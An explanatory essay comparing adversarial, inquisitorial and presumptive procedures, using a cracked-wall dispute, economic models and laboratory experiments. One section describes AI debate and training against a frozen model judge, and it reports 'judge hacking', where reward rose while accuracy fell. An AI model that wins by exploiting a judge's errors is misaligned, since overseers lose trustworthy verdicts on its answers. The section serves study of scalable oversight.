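# Adversarial and inquisitorial procedures, and how participants game them

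## Three ways to settle a disputed question, and what it means to game them

Courts, arbitrators and online forum moderators all decide questions on which people with a stake in the answer disagree. Legal scholars usually sort the methods for deciding such questions into two types. In an adversarial procedure, opposing parties choose and present the evidence and arguments, and a judge decides between them. In an inquisitorial procedure, the judge, or an investigator answerable to the judge, gathers the evidence and asks the questions. The outcome can also depend on a presumption, which is a conclusion that stands until someone brings enough evidence against it. Here, a judge is whoever decides, whether a person, a panel or an AI model, and a party is any participant with a stake in the decision.

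The distinction comes from comparative law but also applies outside courts. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial*, used it to study how volunteer moderators on the chat platform Discord handle complaints about other users. Drawing on earlier studies and twelve interviews, they found that most of these moderators work as inquisitors, collecting the evidence and building the case themselves. They read earlier research as suggesting that people often see adversarial procedures as fairer, while inquisitorial ones lean more towards finding the truth, though both depend heavily on local rules and practice. Both also depend on the participants' experience. People who know a procedure well behave differently from newcomers, so a procedure that leads to the truth among beginners may no longer do so once participants know it well.

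### One dispute under three procedures

Suppose a crack opens across the rear wall of a new house within two years of the owner moving in. The owner blames shallow foundations, while the builder blames a trench that a neighbour dug along the boundary. The disputed question is whether the defect was the builder's fault.

Under an adversarial procedure, each side hires its own engineer. The owner's engineer digs where she expects to find thin concrete, and the builder's engineer photographs the trench. Lawyers question their own witnesses and then the other side's. The judge keeps order, listens, and decides using only the evidence the parties chose to bring. If neither side proves anything, the judge applies the burden of proof, the rule that determines how much evidence is enough and which party loses if the evidence falls short. The burden normally falls on whoever makes the claim, so here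 the owner loses, and a builder with a bad case may do well by producing as little evidence as possible.

Under an inquisitorial procedure, the judge appoints an engineer to examine the foundations, the soil and the trench, and questions the owner, the builder and the neighbour. The parties may propose further tests, but the judge decides whether to order them and can keep investigating even when both parties would prefer to stop. The outcome then depends heavily on what the judge and the engineer think to look for. The burden of proof still matters, because the investigation can end without an answer and somebody must still pay for the wall.

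Under a presumptive procedure, the builder is responsible unless he shows otherwise. French law has roughly this rule for serious building defects. *Article 1792 of the French Civil Code*, in French Business Law's English text, makes every builder "liable as of right" for damage that compromises the solidity of the work or makes it unfit for its purpose, even if the damage results from a defect in the ground. The builder escapes liability by proving an extraneous cause. *The Ten-Year Rule*, by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, says that this liability can last for up to ten years from acceptance of the work and that the owner need not prove fault. The owner of the cracked house would therefore have to show that the damage is serious. The builder would have to bring the evidence about the trench, and he would pay if nobody proved anything about the cause.

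Article 1792 also changes the question slightly. As worded, it leaves a builder liable if he proves only that he worked carefully, because he has to show that something outside his work caused the damage. A presumption doesn't determine who gathers the evidence or asks the questions, so a court could apply this one after a contest between two lawyers or after its own inquiry.

Real legal systems mix these elements, and Wang and colleagues describe them as points on a spectrum with no pure case at either end. The United States is a common-law country in which the parties' lawyers run most trials, but at New York City's Traffic Violations Bureau a single adjudicator, who also does the prosecutor's job, questions the witnesses and sets the fine. In France, a civil-law country, an investigating judge handles the most serious and complex criminal cases and must look for evidence both for and against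 the suspect. If such a case goes to trial, prosecution and defence argue it before a court that does not include the investigating judge. These judicial investigations are uncommon. Investigating judges took on about 33,000 new cases in 2005, a year with 1.1 million criminal rulings, and the police investigated the great majority of the rest under prosecutors' supervision. It therefore seems more useful to apply the labels to the stages of a case than to whole countries.

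### Gaming, and how deeply a party can learn a procedure

Gaming means raising one's chance of a favourable decision by using features of the procedure or the judge that have nothing to do with the truth. The builder games the inspection if he finds out when the engineer is coming and fills and paints over the crack the evening before. Wang and colleagues point out that a Discord user can forge a conversation by copying someone else's name and avatar. A moderator who accepts screenshots as proof may then punish the wrong person.

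Adaptation is broader than gaming. An owner who lost a case for lack of evidence, and now photographs every crack with a date and a ruler beside it, has adapted to the procedure and made the judge's task easier. Much of what good lawyers do is harder to classify, because a well-ordered file helps the judge see what happened but also gives an advantage to whichever side can afford one.

Parties can learn a procedure to different depths, and the shallowest is knowing the rules. An owner who has read Article 1792 will describe the house as unfit to live in, because the builder is liable for unfitness but not for ugliness. A builder who has read the same article will look for a trench to blame. Neither needs any experience to do this, and a lawyer can teach them the rules in an afternoon.

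Learning from repeated cases takes longer, and some parties have more chances to do it than others. A family litigates over a house once, while a large building firm may do so every month. Over the years, the firm learns which engineers the local court trusts and how long a delay the average owner can withstand. It learns this from both its losses and its wins, including wins it did not deserve.

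The deepest kind of gaming is optimising against a particular judge. A party tries many versions of its case on the judge, or on a good copy of the judge, and keeps whatever wins. Human courts give little scope for this because a dispute gets one hearing, or at most a few. Construction arbitration has recently come closer to allowing it. In *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the American Arbitration Association announced an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone. Its use is voluntary, and a human arbitrator reviews each decision, revises it if necessary and issues the award. The American Arbitration Association (2026) then announced a simulator that applies the same reasoning and analysis for the benefit of one party. According to the association's product page, *Resolution Simulator*, that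 party uploads both sides' arguments and evidence and receives a non-binding decision. The page lists "testing strategies" among the simulator's uses. The law firm Dechert, in *Arbitration* (2026), already advises parties to organise their submissions so that an AI system can read them easily, and mentions the simulator as a way to test them.

None of this is improper, and the human arbitrator may well catch what the software misses. But a party that ran thirty versions of its position statement and filed the one with the best simulated result would be selecting partly for the strength of its case and partly for the software's quirks. It could not easily tell which of the two had produced the good result.

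### Accuracy after adaptation

Accuracy after adaptation matters most for a procedure that people will use for years. This is the share of disputes that the judge decides correctly once the parties have learned the procedure and adjusted to it. It can differ a lot from accuracy on the first day, so a procedure that starts out more accurate than another can end up less accurate.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the builder is at fault in 50 of 100 disputes like the one about the wall. One court sends an engineer who works through a published checklist. While the builders are new to the procedure, the engineer identifies 45 of the 50 who are at fault and clears 45 of the 50 who are not, so 90 decisions are correct. After a few years the builders know the checklist, and those at fault hide the listed symptoms before the visit. The engineer now identifies only 20 of them and still clears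 45 of the blameless, so the number of correct decisions falls to 65.

A second court holds a hearing with two opposed sides. Novice advocates leave out good evidence and ask poor questions, and the judge gets 35 cases right in each group, or 70 in all. Experienced advocates on both sides find the missing soil report and expose the weak witness, and the judge gets 40 right in each group, or 80 in all. If only the builders have experienced advocates, the judge identifies only 15 of the 50 builders at fault and clears 45 of the others, for a total of 60 correct decisions.

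| Correct decisions out of 100 (invented) | Novices on both sides | Only the builders experienced | Both sides experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection by checklist | 90 | 65 | 65 |
| Hearing with two sides | 70 | 60 | 80 |

A legislator who tested both procedures on first-time litigants would find the inspection 20 points better. Once all the parties had learned, it would be 15 points worse. If only the builders had experience, the inspection would still be slightly better, so a claim that "the parties" have adapted would need to specify which ones.

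Presumptions can also lose accuracy because of which cases people bring. Presuming against builders without looking at any evidence gives the right answer in 50 of these 100 disputes. If owners notice that they win by default and bring 50 more claims against blameless builders, the same presumption is right in only 50 of 150 cases, even though nobody has tampered with evidence.

Adaptation naturally ends at what game theorists call an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no party gains by changing its own while the others keep theirs. Economists who model litigation typically work out what the judge learns at equilibrium. Actual participants may be far from it, which is one reason to run experiments as well.

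In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the ranking does seem to have depended on skill. Human judges answered hard questions about short stories they could not read, relying on experts who had the full text and could reveal short quotations. The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, learned the correct answer after each session so that they could improve and come as close to an equilibrium as the limited data allowed. Judges were right 84% of the time when two human experts argued for opposing answers, and 74% of the time when a single human expert argued for one answer, which was correct in half the cases. When the language model GPT-4 replaced the human experts, the researchers found no difference between the two arrangements.

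Michael and colleagues take this as evidence that more skilful experts make the two-sided arrangement better and the one-sided arrangement worse. That is plausible but not established, because people and GPT-4 differ in more than skill. The researchers also acknowledge that they did not fully control data collection across the conditions and may not have found the best instructions for GPT-4. The experiment does illustrate the risk of testing only with weak participants, because anyone who had run just the GPT-4 half would have concluded that an opponent makes no difference.

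### Training a model on a judge's verdicts

AI researchers study these arrangements because they want to supervise models that know more than the people or weaker models checking them. In the two-sided arrangement, which they call debate, two models argue for opposing answers, or one attacks the other's answer, before a judge. A critic is a model that assesses or attacks another model's answer before the judge decides. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer unopposed.

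Consultancy is one-sided advocacy, though it can look like an inquisitorial procedure because the judge deals with one expert and, in Michael and colleagues' version, may question that expert between speeches. A consultant starts from a conclusion and picks the evidence that suits it, whereas an investigator answerable to the judge has no conclusion to defend and should look for evidence in both directions. In the dispute about the wall, consultancy would be a hearing that only one side's engineer attends. A finding that debate beats consultancy is therefore very weak evidence about whether debate would beat a competent investigation. Michael and colleagues see a difficulty in using an AI system as the neutral investigator, because its training would first have to give it a direct incentive to seek the truth, which is the problem they hope debate will help to solve.

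The incentives come from reinforcement learning, in which a training program rewards each of a model's answers with a numerical score, then adjusts the model slightly to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. When nobody can check the answers directly, the score may come from a judge's verdict. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, for example, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had a weaker model judge each answer eight times. If six of the eight verdicts were favourable, the answering model received 0.75, and in the debate version the critic received the remaining 0.25.

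Training of this kind gives a party far more practice than any litigant gets. In a hypothetical run of 500 rounds, with 100 answers per round and eight verdicts per answer, a single judge would deliver 400,000 verdicts. The party may also be the only one learning. A human judge may begin to recognise a trick after seeing it several times, but Kenton and colleagues kept their judge frozen while the model learned from its verdicts.

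Judge hacking means winning by exploiting a judge's systematic errors rather than by being right. A model can do this without planning to deceive anyone. If a judge is somewhat too ready to accept confident answers, those answers earn more reward whether or not they are right, and training makes them more frequent. This is in effect automatic optimisation against one particular judge. Kenton and colleagues used mathematics problems with known answers, so they could compare the verdicts with the truth. When no critic took part, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. On questions without known answers, only the rise in reward would have been visible.

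## What opposed parties reveal and what they hide

An opponent is supposed to show the judge what a party left out, so that the party can't win with a misleading case. How well this works depends on who holds the evidence, who looks for more, and what the judge infers from missing evidence. Economists have built simple models of these questions, and one of the earliest does not include an opponent.

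### Silence as bad news

Suppose the builder of the cracked house measured the foundations when he poured them. His record shows a depth of 40, 50, 60, 70 or 80 centimetres, and the judge, who has not seen it, thinks each figure equally likely. The builder can produce the record or withhold it, but he cannot alter it. The builder does better the deeper the judge believes the foundations to be.

If the judge assumed that a silent builder had the average figure, he would assume 60 centimetres. A builder whose record shows 70 or 80 would then produce it, because the truth is better for him than the judge's assumption. Once those builders have come forward, a silent builder's figure can only be 40, 50 or 60. These average 50, so a builder with 60 gains by producing his record too. The average then falls to 45, and the builder with 50 comes forward. Only 40 remains, so a judge who hears nothing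 assumes 40. At equilibrium the judge learns every figure, even with nobody arguing against the builder. True but vague statements don't help the builder either, since a sceptical judge who hears "at least 50" will assume exactly 50.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, gave an early version of this argument. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition between parties may be unnecessary if the judge is strategically sophisticated and well informed about both the relevant variables and what the parties want. If the judge falls short on either count, competition does not generally bring everything out, but it can make up for the judge's shortcomings when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

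In the house example, this works even if the judge naively assumes 60 centimetres whenever nobody produces the record, provided the owner has a copy too. If the record says 70 or 80, the builder will produce it. If it says 40 or 50, the owner will. If neither produces it, the assumption is correct. Whatever figure the judge assumes, if it is wrong, one party would do better if the judge knew the truth and can prove it. The judge doesn't need to know how to interpret a party's silence, which is useful when the parties have been through the procedure many times and the judge has not.

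### Where the argument breaks down

Much of this argument depends on the builder being unable to alter the record. If he could freely change 40 to 80, the judge would learn nothing from a figure of 80. *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (Emons and Fluet, 2011), for example, models parties who can distort evidence at a cost.

The judge must also know that the builder has a record. Suppose that half of all builders never measure anything, and that the judge cannot tell them from builders who are hiding something. The judge then credits a silent builder with about 56 centimetres, the average for the two groups combined. Builders with 60 or more still produce their records, but those with 40 or 50 stay silent and get more credit than they deserve. Builders who never measured get a little less than they deserve, since their foundations average 60. A builder who expects bad figures therefore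 has a reason to hide the fact that they keep records, or to stop keeping them.

Disclosure also has to be cheap. If a builder must pay a surveyor to certify the record, and the fee hurts him as much as losing 12 centimetres of credit, the unravelling can stop halfway. Builders with 80 and 70 still do better by paying. The builders who stay silent then average 50, and a builder with 60 would be left with the equivalent of 48 after the fee, so he stays silent too, as do those below him.

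A judge needs some knowledge of the dispute to interpret a party's silence correctly. A builder who plans to blame the subcontractor who poured the concrete may want the foundations to look shallow, and a judge who doesn't know this will draw the wrong conclusion from a missing record. A judge also can't hold the absence of a drainage survey against anyone without knowing that such surveys exist. Sometimes the law forbids drawing any conclusion from silence. Diamond and Zeisel wrote in *Book Review* in 1977 that continental courts could draw conclusions from a criminal defendant's silence but American courts and juries could not, although nobody had found a way to keep the thought out of jurors' minds.

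An opponent removes some of these difficulties, but only under certain conditions. The owner can expose a shallow foundation only if she has the record, or at least knows enough to demand it. The two sides must also want opposite things on the particular issue, and they may not, even when they are fighting bitterly over another. If the owner paid for part of the work in cash to avoid tax, neither she nor the builder will produce the invoice, even if it would show exactly what he agreed to build. In *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*, a 1975 article on the two ways of examining witnesses, Damaska observed that both parties may share an interest in keeping relevant information from the judge.

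### Why two partisans may search harder than one neutral

The discussion so far has assumed that the evidence already exists and that the only question is whether someone will disclose it. In most disputes, someone has to find the evidence, which takes time and money. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why a decision maker might prefer to hire two partisans for this work even if a neutral investigator were available.

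The cracked wall, with invented numbers, can illustrate a simplified version of their argument. The two possible causes are the builder's foundations and the neighbour's trench, and investigating each takes 1 unit of effort. Each investigation turns up evidence with probability 0.3, independently of the other. If the evidence points only to the foundations, the builder pays for the repair, and if it points only to the trench, the neighbour pays. If the court has evidence of both or of neither, it splits the cost between them. The court cannot observe effort, and it can base an investigator's pay only on the decision.

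If a single neutral investigator receives a bonus whenever the court does anything other than split the cost, investigating one cause earns him the bonus with probability 0.30. If he investigates both, he earns it only when exactly one search succeeds, with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.42. The second search adds only 0.12 to his chance of a bonus because the court splits the cost if both succeed. To make that search worth 1 unit of effort, the bonus must be at least 1/0.12, or about 8.3. The court would then pay 3.5 on average for 2 units of effort.

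The court could instead hire two advocates, paying one only if the builder has to pay and the other only if the neighbour does. Each wins if his own search succeeds and his opponent's fails, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. If he doesn't search, he wins nothing. A bonus of 1/0.21, about 4.8, is enough to make each of them search, and the court pays out 2 on average, which just covers their effort. The advantage over using a neutral investigator grows as evidence becomes easier to find. When each search succeeds half the time, the neutral investigator gains nothing from the second search, so no bonus of this kind will make him do it.

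The neutral investigator in this example also has a reason to hide evidence. Once he has proof about the foundations, proof about the trench would cost him his bonus, so if he finds any, he is better off leaving it out of the file. An advocate hides evidence that hurts his side too, but the opposing advocate is looking for it.

The argument depends heavily on the rule about pay. If the court could see and reward each piece of evidence, paying 3.3 per piece would get one neutral investigator to do both searches for the same average of 2. That would remove the advocates' advantage in this example. However, in *Partisan Advocates*, a later model in which payment can depend on the information provided, partisans still cost less to hire than impartial agents. An investigator who takes pride in thorough work, or who expects a superior to read the file, would need a smaller bonus. The argument compares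 advocates with a neutral investigator whose incentives are badly designed, and real investigators vary a good deal in how closely they fit that description.

### Two extremes or one average

Searching harder for evidence helps only if the judge can draw the right conclusion from the results, and advocates show only the results that suit them. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, model this as a statistical problem. Their adversarial court bases its estimate on the most favourable piece of evidence from each party, while their idealised inquisitorial court gathers its own sample and takes the average. They found that neither regime is better in every case.

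A hypothetical example shows how the partisan method can produce the better estimate. Suppose an engineer's test on the wall estimates the builder's share of the blame, and the results are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The true share is the average, 0.5, which the judge does not know. The owner commissions some tests and shows only the highest result, the builder commissions others and shows only the lowest, and the judge takes the midpoint. A neutral investigator would run the same total number of tests and report the mean. Variance measures how widely an estimate scatters from one case to the next, so lower is better.

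| Tests by owner and builder | Average of the midpoint | Variance of the midpoint | Variance of the neutral mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 0.50 | 0.0099 | 0.0083 |
| 10 and 10 | 0.50 | 0.0034 | 0.0042 |
| 20 and 20 | 0.50 | 0.0010 | 0.0021 |
| 20 and 5 | 0.56 | 0.0055 | 0.0033 |

With 10 tests a side, the judge who sees two hand-picked results does better than the investigator who averages all 20. Although the parties discard 18 results, the way they select the other two is informative. The highest of ten results will usually be close to 1 and the lowest of another ten close to 0, so the midpoint is rarely far from 0.5. The judge does better only when each side runs at least 8 tests. With 2 to 7 a side, the extremes vary too much and the mean is better.

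When one party runs more tests than the other, the midpoint shifts in that party's favor. If the owner runs 20 tests and the builder 5, the owner's best result averages about 0.95 and the builder's about 0.17, which moves the midpoint up to 0.56. A judge who knew how many tests each side had run could subtract the extra 0.06, though the estimate would still scatter more than the neutral mean of 25 tests. But neither party has to mention the tests it didn't use, so a party can move the estimate by buying more tests. The number it buys may depend mostly on what it can afford. *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, by Demougin and Deffains, includes this limit in its comparison.

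The ranking also depends on the shape of the distribution. Results spread evenly between 0 and 1 can't fall outside those limits, which keeps the extremes from varying much. A normal distribution has no limits, so one freak result can move the midpoint a long way. If a single test has a variance of 1, the midpoint from 10 tests a side has a variance of about 0.17, compared with 0.05 for the mean of all 20. When the distribution is lopsided, the midpoint is biased even if both sides make equal effort. For example, most repair quotes might be modest and a few very large. If they follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, the midpoint between the highest of ten quotes and the lowest of another ten averages about 1.5.

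Other models differ on which procedure is better. In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, Shin finds the adversarial procedure better even when the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the two parties. In *Settlement Quality in Adversarial and Inquisitorial Systems*, Habib, Mavroidis and Ziegler (2025) study settlements and find adversarial systems better when the parties are evenly matched, and inquisitorial ones better when the asymmetry is more than moderate. They argue that a judge with more power over the parties can limit the bias from the side with lower costs or greater resources. This agrees with the last row of the table, although the mechanism differs.

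### Competing readings of the same evidence

Parties can mislead a judge even when nobody hides anything. In *Adversarial Decision-Making*, Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016) assume that both sides and the court have all the evidence, and that each side offers an interpretation of it. In their model, an interpretation is a probability distribution that might have produced the evidence, and its mean is the amount of damages the party proposes. The court picks the interpretation under which the evidence is more likely.

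If the court never makes a mistake in this comparison, both parties end up proposing the interpretation that best fits the evidence. An owner who asked for a little more would lose to a builder whose proposal fitted slightly better. The court therefore reaches the best interpretation, even though it only chooses between those proposed by interested parties.

Mistakes change the parties' incentives. Froeb and colleagues write the plaintiff's chance of winning as

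P(plaintiff wins) = L_P^λ / (L_P^λ + L_D^λ),

where L_P and L_D are the likelihoods of the plaintiff's and defendant's interpretations and λ measures how precisely the court compares them. At λ = 0 the court is tossing a coin, and each party may as well make the most extreme claim it can. As λ rises towards infinity, the court approaches perfect accuracy. In between, a party that moves its claim away from the best reading wins less often but gets more when it wins, so some exaggeration pays.

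Their worked example has two pieces of evidence, 0.2 and 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and sets λ at 1. If the scale represents shares of a €100,000 claim, the best reading of the evidence supports an award of €34,900. At equilibrium, the owner asks for €50,700 and the builder proposes €25,300. The owner wins 43% of the time, so the average award is €36,200.

The average is therefore biased by only €1,300. The bias favours the owner, who has the weaker evidence and whose claim is further from the best reading of the evidence. She has more room to exaggerate because the evidence lies towards the bottom of the scale. She also chooses a distribution with about twice the variance of the builder's. In effect, she argues that the evidence doesn't prove very much, which makes a high claim easier to reconcile with low figures.

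The small bias probably matters less to the parties than the scatter, because the court awards either €50,700 or €25,300, and both are far from €34,900. A court that could award the weighted average of the two claims would remove the scatter but leave the bias unchanged. Both problems shrink as the court gets better at comparing interpretations or as the evidence grows.

Froeb and colleagues measure the bias by comparison with an inquisitorial court that finds the best interpretation by itself, without error. This comparison favors the inquisitorial court, because a court that struggles to tell which of two engineers has the better explanation may also struggle to choose a good neutral engineer, or to notice when that engineer is wrong. The model does show convincingly that the parties exaggerate because the judge makes mistakes, so advocates who face a more discerning judge will moderate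 their claims even if the rules stay the same.

### Law students as advocates

In the early 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut, the law professor Laurens Walker and the graduate student Allan Lind tested some of these ideas in the laboratory. *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) describes an experiment in which 104 first-year law students acted as attorneys in a case about a tavern fight. One man had knocked a friend to the floor, the friend had stabbed him with a piece of glass, and the issue was whether the stabbing was self-defence. The students used points that they wanted to keep to buy facts about the fight, with each fact taking more points than the last. They then chose which facts to pass on to the judge.

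The researchers told half the students to advance a client's interests, with pay that depended partly on the verdict, and told the other half to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. They also told each student which of these roles the opposing attorney had. They arranged for 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts each student found to favour that student's side.

| Average number of facts bought | 25% favourable | 50% favourable | 75% favourable |
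|---|---|---|---|
| Working for a client, against another client's attorney | 27.5 | 19.6 | 17.0 |
| Working for the court, alongside another who did the same | 19.0 | 21.6 | 23.5 |

Students working for a client searched significantly harder than those working for the court only when most of the facts were against them. In a lopsided case, two opposed attorneys bought a combined average of 44.5 facts, barely more than the 42.5 bought by two who served the court. Competition mostly shifted effort to the losing side. It also didn't increase the number of different facts that reached the judge, which was between 18 and 20 under every arrangement. This supports Dewatripont and Tirole's idea that partisans work for a win, but gives little support to the broader claim that opposition produces more evidence.

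Clients' attorneys passed on almost nothing that hurt their clients, while students working for the court passed on nearly the same mix of facts they had found. When two clients' attorneys faced each other over evidence that split 25–75, the judge received a split of about 36–64. This was largely because the weaker side bought 27.5 facts, of which about 7 helped it, while the stronger side bought only 17, of which about 13 helped. If each showed only its helpful facts, the judge would see 7 against 13, or 35–65. If both had searched equally hard, showing only helpful facts would have preserved the original balance, so the distortion came from the difference in effort.

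Whether this makes the judge's impression more or less accurate depends on why the first facts were lopsided. Lind and colleagues point out that an early sample can be unrepresentative by chance, and the extra investigation then corrects for that. But if the facts really do favour one side by three to one, the case looks closer to the judge than it is. The weaker side also has an advantage in Froeb and colleagues' model, but there it comes from exaggeration rather than effort.

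A smaller result was that students acting as clients' attorneys passed on slightly more unfavourable facts when they expected to face another client's attorney than when they expected someone working for the court. Lind and colleagues suspected that highly motivated attorneys had misread some bad facts as good ones. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), a review of the psychology of adversarial roles, supports the general idea that people who take a side come to interpret the evidence in its favour. Diamond and Zeisel suggested a more tactical explanation, that an attorney may admit a damaging fact early because the opponent will reveal it anyway. Criminal defence lawyers do this when they ask their own clients about previous convictions.

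Diamond and Zeisel also doubted that lawyers outside the laboratory would put extra effort into weak cases. Each student had only one case, but a public defender with a full caseload might well respond to unfavourable evidence by seeking a plea bargain and spending the time on a more promising client. Lawyers who have learned from experience which cases they can win may search least for evidence in the weak ones, which would reverse the experiment's result.

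In an experiment that the same three researchers published in 1972, college students acted as judges in a similar case. They heard 50 factual statements, half favouring the defendant and half against him. Some students heard all 50 from one person, while others heard a prosecutor present one half and a defence counsel the other. The researchers had first led half of the students to expect guilt by reading them cases in which similar behaviour was mostly unlawful. These biased students gave more guilty verdicts after hearing a single presenter than after hearing two opposed ones. Among unbiased students, the number of presenters made no significant difference. Diamond and Zeisel thought that judges might discount what an obvious partisan said but be less wary of someone who seemed balanced.

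Damaska accepted these results but argued that they did not measure truth-finding. The student judges were given every statement as established fact and never had to decide whether a witness was mistaken or lying, so the exercise resembled closing arguments more than a hearing of evidence. The experiment also had no independent standard for the correct verdict, so the judges who followed their bias may have been right about the stabbing. An arrangement that makes judges slower to convict will reduce false convictions but can also increase false acquittals, and the experiment could not count either.

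## Judge-led investigation and where it can be exploited

When a property owner and a builder are in a dispute but both want to hide an invoice for cash work, a judge who can send for it has an advantage over one who has to wait for the parties to produce it. But judge-led procedure relies heavily on one person's questions, and parties can learn to anticipate them.

### From the file to the decision

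The legal scholar John Langbein's 1985 account of the German courts is a well-known defence of judge-led civil procedure. Parisi (2002), in *Rent-Seeking Through Litigation*, draws on it to describe a typical civil-law case. In the dispute about the wall, the owner would file her claim, the builder would answer, and the judge would read both. The court would then hold several hearings rather than a single trial, and at each one the judge would say which factual questions he still wanted to look into. He might start with the depth of the foundations and leave the subcontractor's concrete for later, or skip it if the first answer made it irrelevant.

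The judge also decides the order of the evidence, and there is no "plaintiff's case" followed by a "defendant's case". Langbein regarded that sequence as traffic rules for partisans presenting facts to a judge who starts out knowing nothing. The judge goes through the evidence in detail before deciding, and is mostly free of formal rules about how much weight to give each piece.

Parisi thinks this saves money. In systems with a separate pretrial stage, such as that of the United States, lawyers collect anything that might matter, because evidence they don't disclose then is often inadmissible later. If a judge says early on that the drainage is irrelevant, neither side has to pay for a drainage survey.

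Opponents of judicial control object mainly to giving judges so much power. In a debate with the economist Gordon Tullock, who defended the inquisitorial system, Richard Posner argued in 1988 that the parties should shape a case because they bear its costs and benefits. He doubted that shifting power to judges would improve the courts. Parker's *Comparative Civil Procedure and Transnational "Harmonization"* (2009) criticised a proposal for uniform international principles that would have removed party control from American procedure.

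The two systems are closer in practice than this dispute suggests. Parisi quotes the procedure scholars Geoffrey Hazard and Michele Taruffo, who observed that the civil-law judge is "highly dependent on the parties for presentation of the evidence", while common-law judges may investigate but rarely do. Cavallini and Cirillo (2025) note that American proceedings historically had inquisitorial features. In civil cases, then, the parties supply most of the evidence in both Germany and the United States, and the two systems differ mostly in who controls the questioning.

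### What the parties can exploit

A judge's hints about what matters save the parties money, but they also help the parties prepare. A builder who learns at the first hearing that the judge cares about drainage has until the second to find a helpful surveyor. A judge who asks the same questions in every case gives a large building firm even more warning. Police interrogators often withhold this kind of information. *Custodial Interrogations* (Ispano and Vida, 2020) models a suspect who knows whether he is guilty and roughly how strong the evidence is likely to be, while only the investigators know what they actually have. A guilty suspect who lies therefore risks being disproved by evidence he hasn't seen. A civil judge who shares the file and announces his questions gives up most of this advantage, but he has good reason to, because the parties need to know what they are answering.

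A judge also relies on information from the people he is investigating. He can order the builder to hand over the foundation record, but only if he knows or suspects that it exists. Otherwise, the builder can answer every question truthfully without mentioning it.

An investigating judge may also commit to a theory too early. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued that hearing from two opposed advocates reduces the effect of a decision maker's initial bias, and the 1972 experiment with student judges gave his argument some support. An investigator's first theory can do more damage than a listener's because it determines what he looks for next. If the builder's photographs of the trench are the first thing in the file, the judge may appoint a specialist to report on the soil, and nobody may ever measure the foundations.

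Parisi cites the economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer, who traced the French system to the need to protect law enforcers from litigants' violence and bribes. On their account, England in the 12th and 13th centuries was peaceful enough to rely on juries, while France needed judges employed by the state. This favours professional judges where powerful litigants are the danger. However, a judge who relies on the state for protection is also under its control, which is a serious weakness when investigating a minister or a minister's friend.

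### One investigator looking for guilt and innocence

An investigator may also stop too soon even without bias or outside pressure. In the earlier example based on Dewatripont and Tirole, each search succeeds with probability 0.3, and a single investigator earns a bonus only if the court blames exactly one party. Suppose he can now finish one search before deciding whether to start the other.

If the investigator starts with the foundations and finds evidence against the builder, he stops, because evidence against the neighbour could only cost him his bonus. If he finds nothing, he turns to the trench. In this order, the builder pays the whole bill in 30% of cases. If the investigator starts with the trench instead, the builder pays the whole bill only when the first search fails and the second succeeds, which happens in 21% of cases (0.7 × 0.3). Whichever search comes first, in 9% of cases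 there is evidence of both causes to find, but the court hears about only one. A builder who understands this will try hard to get the trench investigated first.

An investigator paid a bonus only for evidence against a suspect would act like a prosecutor, and one paid only for evidence that clears him would act like a defence lawyer. A flat salary gives the investigator no financial reason to favour either side, but also none to search for both kinds of evidence. French investigating judges have a duty to do so, but it is hard to enforce when nobody else knows what another week's work would have found.

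Posner conceded in 1999 that a judge can, in principle, keep searching until the next piece of evidence is no longer worth the time and money needed to find it, whereas competing parties may produce too much or too little. In practice, professional pride, the prospect of promotion and review by a higher court may all push a judge to search that thoroughly, but a judge could also build a good career by clearing files quickly.

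### When exaggeration costs money

Emons and Fluet set aside the problem of finding evidence. In their model both parties know exactly how much the builder owes, and the judge knows only the average and spread of such claims. A party who testifies pays a fixed cost γ plus a cost for distorting the truth, so that the total is

γ + κ(claim − truth)².

The squared term makes the cost of distortion rise faster than its size, which might reflect experts charging more for larger distortions. A high κ makes distortion costly.

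In an invented example, the builder owes €60,000 in a type of case where the average is €50,000. Testifying costs €2,000. Exaggerating adds €1,250 to that if the exaggeration is €5,000, or €5,000 if it is €10,000. The judge can leave testimony to the parties (the model's adversarial procedure) or choose whom to hear (its inquisitorial procedure).

| Who testifies | Owner's claim | Builder's claim | Total cost of testimony | Award |
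|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever chooses to | €68,000 | Silent | €5,200 | €60,000 |
| The owner, on the judge's orders | €70,000 | Not heard | €7,000 | €60,000 |
| Both, on the judge's orders | €65,000 | €55,000 | €6,500 | €60,000 |

The award is correct in every row because the judge knows how much each party exaggerates and corrects for it. An owner who testifies alone on the judge's orders adds €10,000, and the judge subtracts it. She would gain nothing by being honest, since he would subtract €10,000 anyway. She doesn't add more than €10,000 because each further euro would raise the award by one euro but cost more than a euro to support. In general, a party in her position exaggerates by 1/(2κ).

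When the judge hears both parties, he gives each claim half the weight. Another euro of exaggeration then raises the award by only 50 cents, so each party exaggerates by 1/(4κ), half as much as a party heard alone. Hearing both parties doubles the fixed cost of testifying but halves the total cost of distortion, so it is cheaper overall when the fixed cost is low and distortion makes up much of the total.

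If the parties can choose whether to testify, they never both do so. One informative testimony is enough for the judge to work out the truth, so a second party would pay to appear without changing the outcome. When the true amount is within γ of the average, here between €48,000 and €52,000, neither party finds it worthwhile to testify, and the judge awards €50,000. By coming forward, an owner therefore shows that she is owed at least €52,000. This gives her a credible starting point, and she exaggerates less than she would if the judge had summoned her alone.

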